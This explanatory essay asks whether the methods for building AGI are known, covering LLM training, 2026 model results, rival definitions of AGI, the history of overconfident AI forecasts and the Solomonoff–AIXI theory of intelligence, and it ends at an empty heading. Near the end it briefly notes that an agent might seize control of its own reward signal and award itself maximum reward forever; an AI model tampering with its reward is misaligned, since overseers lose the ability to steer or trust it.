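# Is the knowledge needed to build AGI already known, or is the theory of intelligence still missing?

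## What would it mean to know how to build AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, unlike AI that does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers disagree about how much remains to be discovered first. Some think today's methods will suffice, given enough computing power, data and engineering. Others think at least one essential idea is missing. The two sides often talk past each other because they are answering different questions. One question is whether anyone has methods that would produce AGI. Another is whether anyone can explain intelligence, or the systems that already show some of it. A third is how far one can predict progress without such an explanation.

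The goal of building AGI is older than the term. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 workshop. The proposal, quoted in Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Over the next fifty years, people came to apply the label to almost any clever program. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 and hardly anyone noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, came up with the same term a few years later as the title for a book by researchers who wanted to return to the original goal.

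Under McCarthy's conjecture, researchers would first understand a mental faculty well enough to describe it, and then build it. The systems that prompted the present debate were developed differently.

### How developers make a current model

The leading systems of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are large language models (LLMs). Each is built around a neural network, a very long mathematical function made of simple operations stacked in layers. The network takes in text as rows of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights (also called parameters) or more. The weights start out random,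 so the network initially produces gibberish.

Training means adjusting the weights. The developer first chooses a measure of error, the loss. For next-word prediction the loss on one word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and certainty gives zero. Calculus then yields, for every weight at once, the slope of the loss: how much it would rise or fall if that weight changed a little. Gradient descent is the rule of taking a small step downhill and repeating:

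new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Pretraining applies this rule to an enormous body of text. Developers don't explicitly teach the network grammar, chemistry or human motives, but it cannot predict the next word of a chemistry textbook well unless its weights come to hold some chemistry. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that next-word prediction is nominally a single narrow task, yet doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world. The loss falls along fairly smooth curves, called scaling laws, as developers add computing power, data and parameters.

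The next stage is reinforcement learning. The network produces whole answers or carries out whole tasks, and something scores the results. The scorer may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring sequences of tokens more probable. Where a computer can do the scoring, developers can run vast numbers of attempts without human involvement. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic, to train Astra, and for the first time gave other models a significant role in supervising the training.

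The last ingredient is extra computation at the time of answering. The model's weights stay fixed, but it writes out lengthy intermediate working before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the effect on a set of small abstract games that come with no stated rules or goal. Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting for reasoning effort, 38.6% at "medium", 54.8% at "high" and 62.7% at "max", although it scored 35.2% at "none", twice the "low" figure. The software around the model mattered more than the setting. When ARC Prize let the model carry its hidden working from one move to the next, instead of only written notes, Astra scored above 96% at every setting.

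In this procedure, developers choose the shape of the network, the data, the loss and the scoring, but they don't design reasoning, memory or planning. Abilities like these emerge from training, and developers test the model to find out which ones it has.

### What the models can do, and whether that is AGI

By late 2026 the results are remarkable but uneven. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The models can also operate ordinary software. Astra, for example, can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return from a wage form. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes giving Fable 5.2 a tiny keyboard with light-up keys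 and no public instructions. From one prompt, the model worked out the controls and wrote six games. It also turned W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course into a website that Mollick estimates would have taken people months, although the first version was accurate but joyless and the model did not notice. The models are much less reliable than their best results suggest. Huxiu's commentary puts the time Astra can work independently at 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes with an 80% rate. The research group Epoch AI tested the models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top two models, Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six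 models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of science at the University of California, San Diego, argues with Belkin and other colleagues in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that current LLMs are AGI by reasonable standards. Johnson sets out their reasoning in an article for the university. They take general intelligence to mean breadth across many domains with real depth within them. It cannot require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual human has either, and it need not copy the human brain or exceed it. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert work, such as gold-medal olympiad performance and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. LLMs had cleared the first two when the paper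 was written in February 2026, and the mathematics since then bears on the third. They also argue that inventing facts does not disqualify a model, since people have false memories.

If Chen is right, the procedure described in the last few paragraphs has already produced AGI, so we know how to build it.

His argument is strongest against demands that most people would also fail, and weaker where a model lacks something that every healthy adult has. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues have proposed a definition that exposes such gaps. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It assigns ten points out of a hundred to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence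 tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. GPT-5 is old by now, and newer models would almost certainly do better on reasoning and vision. The equal weights are also a choice, and they deduct only ten points for a complete lack of lasting memory, which would soon get an employee fired.

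Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, counts a system as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do on a computer. This standard is narrower because it leaves out physical work and dealing with people. By this standard, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

Current systems fall furthest short of AGI when it is defined by how efficiently they learn. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies took it up, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would have read far less than a person and would reason better. Bach is asking for sample efficiency, the ability to acquire a skill from little data or experience. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra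 needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI, because the games are small and closed-ended, unlike the real world. ARC Prize also measures efficiency by the moves a finished model makes in an unfamiliar game. If everything that went into the model beforehand is counted, as Bach proposes, a system that has read more text than anyone could in many lifetimes is a very slow learner, even if it picks up a game quickly.

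So whether people think the recipe for AGI is known often depends on what they mean by AGI. By Chen's standard the recipe is already known, and by Mollick's it nearly is, while by Bach's standard, pretraining looks like the wrong kind of method altogether. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but even its own leaders disagree about whether they have reached it. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that he personally believed OpenAI had. Within about ten days of that, according to Huxiu, its chief executive said that it was not quite there and its chief research officer said it was 80% of the way. If AGI means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, Epoch's evidence on office work is more telling, and it suggests that AGI has not been reached yet.

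### Recipe and theory

Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, is one of Chen's co-authors, so he holds that AGI has arrived. He also told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". These views are compatible because "knowing how to build AGI" can refer to at least four kinds of knowledge, and a field can have some of them without the others.

The easiest thing to know about building AGI is that general intelligence is possible. The human brain has it, with a kilogram and a half of tissue running on about 20 watts, so physics allows general intelligence on a small energy budget. But an engineer can do very little with that knowledge alone.

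A specification goes further and states exactly what the ideal system would do. In chess, for example, the best move is the one that leads to the best result when both players play perfectly to the end of the game. This definition is precise and correct, but it is useless for building a chess program because no computer could ever search all the continuations. Researchers have also written formal measures of intelligence, which Nguyen of Google DeepMind regards as idealizations to study rather than as foundations for the field.

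A recipe is a set of methods that would produce AGI if someone carried them out with an amount of computing power, data and engineering that the world could supply, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. Methods that would need more than that are only a specification.

A theory is a body of principles that explains why a system works and predicts what a new one will do. Nguyen uses physics as the standard of comparison, where the gravity that pulls a stone to the ground also holds the Moon in its orbit. Deep learning, the family of methods that trains many-layered neural networks, also has regularities. For instance, more computing power tends to improve performance, and a model that trains on new data tends to lose some of what it learned before. But most such regularities hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them. Although a neural network's makers have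 every weight and every line of code, they lack a way to make sense of billions of numbers acting together.

Recipe and theory can come apart in either direction:

| | With a theory | Without a theory |
|---|---|---|
| **With a recipe** | Engineers can build AGI and say beforehand what a new design will do. Rocketry is in this position. | Engineers can build AGI but must test each system to learn what it does. Steam engines were like this before thermodynamics. |
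| **Without a recipe** | Researchers can explain general intelligence but cannot yet build it. Alan Turing described the universal computer in 1936, years before anyone built one. | Researchers can do neither. Alchemists who tried to turn lead into gold were here. |

Bergen puts today's AI in the top right-hand cell. Someone who agrees with him that the theory is missing, but thinks LLMs will stall short of AGI, puts it in the bottom right. It is hard to tell in advance which of them is right, because without a theory the only sure test of a recipe is to carry it out. A laboratory may believe for years that it has the recipe and be wrong, or the right methods may already be published while nobody has the computing power to find out that they work. With a good theory, researchers could settle much of this on paper, which is the main reason the missing theory matters even to people who only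 want to know when AGI will come.

### Does AI have a paradigm?

Arguments about the maturity of AI often use the vocabulary of Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, whose central term is "paradigm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm gives scientists puzzles to solve and the tools for solving them. Before a field has a paradigm, it is in its pre-paradigm period, when rival schools have their own procedures and theories and disagree about the basics. Once a paradigm takes hold, the field settles into normal science, in which scientists solve puzzles without questioning the framework. Kuhn used the term "anomalies" for the troubling puzzles they fail to solve. A crisis arises when scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with these anomalies, and it may end with a new paradigm replacing the old one.

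In Kuhn's narrower sense of the word, a paradigm is an exemplar, a concrete achievement that newcomers study and then imitate. Normal science holds together mainly because scientists agree on exemplars, which they can do without being able to explain them. Deep learning fits this description well. Its practitioners share exemplary results that everyone tries to match or beat, a stock of puzzles (lower the loss, raise the benchmark score) and a common set of tools. They largely agree on what to try next, and they can do so without agreeing on why it works.

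Kuhn's scheme fits AI imperfectly. His great exemplars, such as Newton's *Principia*, contained a theory, and a scheme drawn from physics and chemistry may not suit a field that is at least half engineering. Still, the terms help distinguish a pre-paradigm field, which has no agreed methods, from a pre-theoretical one, which has results and techniques but no agreed explanatory principles. People often confuse the two. AI in 2026 is no longer pre-paradigm but, if Nguyen and Bergen are right, it is still pre-theoretical.

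Judging whether it is also heading for a crisis requires telling anomalies from ordinary puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, shows how hard that is at the time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two of the strongest models of the day scored 0.43% and 0.18% on games that people can solve. They could see what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. A sceptic could fairly have called this an anomaly, a sign that the whole approach lacked something. ARC Prize itself had expected the number of actions to remain a dividing line between people and machines. By September Astra had crossed that line, and Fried's account of how OpenAI trained the model mentions a larger run and supervision by other models, but no break with established methods. Faisal reports that the foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027,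 with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. If the first models to take it score close to zero, the scores alone will not show whether the failure is an anomaly or a puzzle that existing methods will soon solve.

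## How often has the field believed it already had the answer?

No theory settles whether today's methods are enough, so people often turn to history. AI researchers have several times thought they had the main idea and only had to work out the rest, and each time far more remained than they expected. But their beliefs differed from case to case, and most of them claimed less than people usually say they did.

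### Programs that reason

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They wrote that existing computers might be too small and slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They blamed people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines. They didn't claim to know how to build a thinking machine, but they underestimated how much work and hardware it would take. One problem on their list was how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts. That approach eventually worked, on machines with vastly more capacity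 than any in 1955.

Herbert Simon was much bolder. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw he had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), compared these forecasts with what had happened since. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

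By 1976 Newell and Simon had turned their confidence into the hypothesis that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* defines such a system as a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), combines them into larger structures, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. A structure can designate an object, which means the machine can use it to affect the object or to let its own behaviour depend on the object. A structure can also designate a process, which the machine then carries out. General-purpose computers come close to this description. By "necessary" Newell and Simon meant that any generally intelligent system, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that people can organize any large enough symbol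 system so that it shows intelligence of human scope.

Newell and Simon said that the hypothesis could be false. In its favour they cited two decades of programs that did tasks calling for intelligence, models of human problem solving drawn from people thinking aloud, and the lack of any equally specific rival theory. Any limits had "not yet become apparent", they wrote. They thought such systems solve problems by heuristic search, which means generating candidate solutions and testing them, with rules of thumb for what to try next. But they admitted that how a system works out the possible moves in an unfamiliar situation was still at the frontier of research. "Sufficient" here means only that the class of machines contains an intelligent one, without specifying how to find it. In the previous section's terms, they had no recipe, and what they had fell slightly short of a specification.

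Whether the hypothesis was false depends on what counts as a symbol. If the ones and zeros in a computer's memory count, a large language model is a symbol system too, and the hypothesis claims only that intelligence can be digital. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, point out that anyone but a dualist or a mystic would then accept that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. On a stricter reading, symbols must stand for identifiable things, as they do in the programs Newell and Simon wrote. An LLM's knowledge is spread across billions of weights, so to the extent that LLMs are generally intelligent, they are evidence against the claim that such symbols are necessary.

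### Cyc and the missing knowledge

Researchers who built expert systems, which flourished until the late 1980s, seemed to think that reasoning was more or less solved and that the remaining work was collecting knowledge. They encoded a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them. Mycin, for instance, diagnosed blood diseases this way. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that getting rules out of experts could take years or even decades, that rules that made sense alone misfired when combined with many others, and that the systems made mistakes about common-sense matters.

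Doug Lenat concluded that the systems needed more knowledge, of a more everyday kind. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) proposed writing down what an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know. For example, someone who reads "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. That inference requires knowing how news travels and that only the living can hear it. Over about ten years, the project, Cyc, would encode the roughly 30,000 articles of a one-volume encyclopedia and the common sense needed to understand them. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years of data entry. In 1985 each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but Lenat's team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to one new entry per ten articles. Unusually, they also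 wrote down what would count as failure at each stage and how they would respond.

Lenat (1995) expected Cyc to start learning by itself in the mid-1990s, once it had a critical mass of a million hand-written axioms. It would then gather further knowledge through language understanding and machine learning. In *When Will Machines Learn?* he predicted that Cyc would set off a renaissance in machine learning later in the 1990s, but when the renaissance came, Cyc was not the cause. Lenat still believed that deep learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). He said that excelling at Go was very different from holding long conversations that lead people to decisions about human life.

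In 1995, Lenat argued that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve some ambiguities that are trivial for anyone who knows a little about the things described. A standard example is the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small". Early versions of ChatGPT took "it" to be the trophy, but later versions correctly chose the suitcase, without anyone having to enter facts about luggage by hand. Lenat was right that machines needed an enormous stock of everyday knowledge, but wrong that people would have to enter it manually.

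### The return of neural networks

Neural networks had been the rival approach all along. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe two early schools. One treated minds as symbol systems, studied problem solving and used logic. The other simulated neurons, studied learning and used statistics. The learning school began to gain ground in the late 1980s as data became plentiful.

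Machine learning advanced by automating work that people had done by hand. Early learning algorithms found rules in data, but someone still had to turn a medical scan into features such as "inflammation". Deep networks learned the features from raw images, though many still needed people to label the examples. Training models to predict the next word removed most of the labelling too, since the text itself supplies the right answer. At each stage researchers could name the bottleneck, a new method overcame it, and then another appeared. Current claims that scaling these methods will be enough belong to this same episode, which isn't over, so nobody can yet judge whether they are right.

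Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* treats the move to data-driven methods as a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense, in which the field replaced its exemplars, or model achievements, and its goals and expectations changed with them. The old exemplars may help explain the earlier overconfidence. When chess and logic were the exemplars, a program that proved theorems seemed to cover a good part of intelligence. Researchers could easily overlook tasks the program couldn't attempt, such as recognizing a face, because every child could do them.

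### The sceptics' record

Dreyfus wrote his critique as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that had hired him to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon (Brey 2001). He found that research on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded quickly on easy cases and then stagnated, while pattern recognition had not had even the easy successes. He remarked that by the researchers' standard of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. He also compared them to alchemists, an insult that machine-learning researchers revived in a 2017 dispute about their own methods.

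Dreyfus argued that people avoid the searching that computers must do. A chess player notices an undefended rook because cues at the edge of attention draw the eye to it. Someone betting on a horse may need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Endlessly many facts might matter in this way, so a program that checks them all never finishes, and a program with a fixed list will sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, but would make only slight headway with chess, Go and difficult proofs, and none with ordinary language or the recognition of varied patterns. He suspected that "the boundary is near".

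Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadlines, and right that hand-written rules would not master everyday language. But machines have since passed nearly every limit he drew, including the ones he thought absolute. Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a computer that works naturally with patterns and vague similarities and whose individual components have no easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus thought such a computer could not be digital, because simulating the brain digitally would require equations nobody knew and take far too long. Machines passed his limits because engineers didn't need the brain's equations to train a useful network on digital chips.

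The other famous critique, the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), had more immediate consequences. Britain's Science Research Council had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of AI, and he spent two months on it. The report blamed much of the disappointment with the field on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows so fast that extra computing power hardly helps. Lighthill argued that general methods had failed for this reason, and that programs worked only when programmers built in detailed human knowledge of a particular problem. He called money spent on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and the recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach". McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field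 and referred to no specific papers. The British academic establishment still lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

Lighthill was right about the methods of his day, and right to distrust scientists who wrote to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge. But computers now read handwriting, transcribe speech and translate well enough for everyday commercial use. His more general lesson has not held up either. He thought it a serious setback for AI that a search program needed people to estimate how close each position was to the goal. Networks can now learn such estimates without people supplying them, and the most capable systems of 2026 are also among the most general.

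### Ninety-five dated predictions

A few famous episodes may be unrepresentative, so a larger sample helps. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer when several experts had replied. He then compared the 62 by experts with the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts.

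The experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Twenty-one of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same spread of waiting times. Only 12 of 55 forecasters placed AI within five years of the end of their own expected lifespan, which contradicts the popular theory that people tend to predict it will arrive around then.

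The wide spread of the predictions is the most telling result, because when experts disagree by fifty years, most of them must be badly wrong. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence, since it concerns how far ahead people looked, not whether they were right. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 can't be marked wrong before 2030. The sample is probably skewed too. MIRI, the research institute where Sotala worked, points out that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a prediction.

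Armstrong and Sotala also explain why expertise might not help here. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and forecasters of AI get almost none. The kind of work that remains also matters, because people can estimate reasonably well how long "grind" (hard work and money) will take, but not when an insight will arrive. Many forecasters had extrapolated computer speed to some figure for the brain without showing that no insight was needed. The "biological anchors" report of 2020 made a far more careful argument of this kind. A later study by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*, examined five famous predictions, including those of Dartmouth and Dreyfus, and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

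### How much a base rate can carry

The pessimistic inference is that confidence in a method has always been premature in AI, so it is probably premature now. One can put a rough number on it with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a short record:

probability of success next time = (past successes + 1) / (past attempts + 2)

If there have been four failed programmes, the chance that the present one succeeds is 1/6, or about 17%. But the count is arbitrary. Early search programs, the symbol system hypothesis, expert systems and Cyc shared people and assumptions, and treating them as one long symbolic programme gives 1/3. Counting every overhyped subfield separately, for a total of ten, gives 1/12. The programmes also weren't all attempts at the same thing. Of the people described above, only Simon in 1957 came close to announcing that existing methods would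 soon cover the whole range of human thought.

Reasoning from an unbroken run of failures has a further problem, because every invention has such a run behind it until it first works. Powered aeroplanes had the same record in 1902, a year before the first successful flight.

So the base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about present methods should adjust it. A probability of 1/6 is odds of 1 to 5. If results as good as those of 2026 are five times as likely from a method that will reach AGI as from one that will stall, the odds become even. If they are only twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 5, a probability of about 29%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it affects the estimate more than the history does.

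There are reasons to think the ratio is well above one. The Logic Theorist proved theorems that people had already proved, and Mycin dealt only with blood diseases. No earlier research programme produced a single system that could converse, write software and do research mathematics. But every generation had results that its predecessors lacked. Expert systems, for example, were more useful than the puzzle solvers before them, and they still led to a dead end.

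The history is more useful for showing where the same error might recur. Simon and the builders of expert systems went wrong by generalizing from tasks that suited their methods to tasks that did not. Today's models have had their most striking successes in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and supply unlimited practice. Anyone worried about repeating the error would therefore learn less from the next proof than from how models handle work without automatic checking or unlimited practice, such as learning an unfamiliar job over several months from a handful of mistakes.

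## Is there a theory of intelligence?

Simon and the builders of expert systems had no precise account of what they were trying to build. Several now exist, and the most developed is mathematical. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an ideal way to act, in the form of an imaginary agent called AIXI. Hutter and Shane Legg, who both now work at Google DeepMind, then turned AIXI into a measure of intelligence.

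### An ideal way to predict

Any set of observations fits infinitely many explanations. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k, where k is the position in the sequence, gives 10 as the next number. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well but gives 58. Nearly everyone says 10, because people prefer simple explanations (Occam's razor). Solomonoff made this preference exact by treating explanations as computer programs and counting shorter programs as simpler.

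The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the list will print them. The exact length depends on the reference machine, the idealized general-purpose computer that runs the programs.

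Solomonoff induction treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves its weight. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. If the rule 2k took 20 bits to write and the longer formula took 45, the odds in favour of 10 over 58 would be 2^25 to one, or about 34 million to one.

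When this method predicts a sequence of zeros and ones generated by a program, the number of wrong predictions never exceeds a fixed multiple of the program's length, however long the sequence is.

### From prediction to action

An agent has a harder problem than a predictor, because its actions affect both what happens and what it gets to see. In Hutter's set-up the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number saying how well things are going. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and repeats three steps:

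1. It multiplies each environment's starting weight, 2^(−K), by the probability which that environment gave to everything observed so far. It then rescales the weights to add up to one.
2. For every possible plan, it works out the expected future reward in each environment and averages these figures using the weights. A plan here is a complete rule for what to do after any sequence of events.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and starts again.

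AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. It chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, so it experiments when the result is likely to raise later rewards and stops when learning more would add little reward.

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, from a fly to a superhuman machine. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they distilled from psychologists' definitions, and wrote it as

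Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, described only by how it acts after any given history.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including its rule for giving rewards. The rewards therefore define the goal.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
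- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy example shows how the sum works. An agent presses one of two buttons in each of ten rounds, and each correct press earns a reward of 0.1. Suppose only three environments exist, with the made-up complexities in the table.

| Agent | Left always pays (K = 2, weight 1/4) | Right always pays (K = 3, weight 1/8) | Left pays in odd rounds, right in even ones (K = 5, weight 1/32) | Υ |
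|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.266 |
| Alternates, starting with left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
| AIXI for these three environments | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.391 |

The first agent's score is 1/4 × 1.0 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/32 × 0.5. The AIXI agent also begins with left. If that pays nothing, right must always pay, and the agent has lost only one round. If left does pay, two environments remain, with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the simpler one, so the agent presses left again. If the second press pays nothing, it alternates from then on. No agent can score higher than 0.391 here. The agent that always alternates is perfect in the most complex environment but still comes last. Legg and Hutter judge the chess computer Deep Blue in the same way, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

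The theory does settle some things. It defines intelligence without referring to human beings, and it describes an ideal agent that scores highest by that definition. It also explains how general intelligence is possible despite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. These theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives simple environments more weight. If our world is also fairly simple in this sense, a learner that favours simple explanations will do well in it.

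### Three objections

Nobody can compute K in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest for something requires knowing whether each shorter candidate will ever finish running, and Turing proved that no method can always determine this. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no pattern, and statisticians have useful tests of randomness even though no one can check a sequence for every pattern. A practical test of intelligence could try agents on a random sample of environments and replace K with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Joel Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they accept that the original measure can't evaluate real agents directly.

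The reply is fair, but the definition can't help in the cases people argue about. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might do better than humans across all computable environments.

The choice of reference machine is a more damaging problem. Suppose another machine swapped the complexities of the first and third toy environments. The agent that always presses left would then score 0.156 and the one that alternates 0.328, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen, but expected switching between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

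Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly AIXI can behave with a poor choice of universal machine. They took an arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing, and constructed a machine on which it is a simple hypothesis that any departure from the policy leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. In one version, AIXI gives this hypothesis a probability of about 99%. It then expects less than 1% of the maximum reward from departing from the policy, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. AIXI never discovers that the hypothesis is false, because an agent that always follows the policy observes the same things whether or not hell exists. If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

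The choice of universal Turing machine can therefore bring AIXI's intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or give an agent that does nothing a score close to the maximum. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this weakness because it sees the right answer after every guess. Its bias wears off, and changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its bias can persist.

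These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. The contrivance can also be small. In the 99% example, programs for the original machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the rigged one. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. Such an agent approaches the best possible average performance whatever the machine, but only by taking actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI, which Hutter invented, is only a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

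The theory also treats the agent as separate from its world. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so it can't consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI. A real AI system runs on hardware that its own actions could damage, among people and machines that try to predict it. It might also gain control of its own reward signal, and Legg and Hutter admit that a perfect agent with that power could give itself the maximum reward forever.

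*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) answers much of this objection in theory. Its agents predict their own future actions as well as their future observations, so they have to treat themselves as part of the universe they are uncertain about. Ideal agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another and cooperate in ways that AIXI agents, which are separate from their environment, can't. However, they are no easier to build than AIXI.

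### Efficiency and surprise

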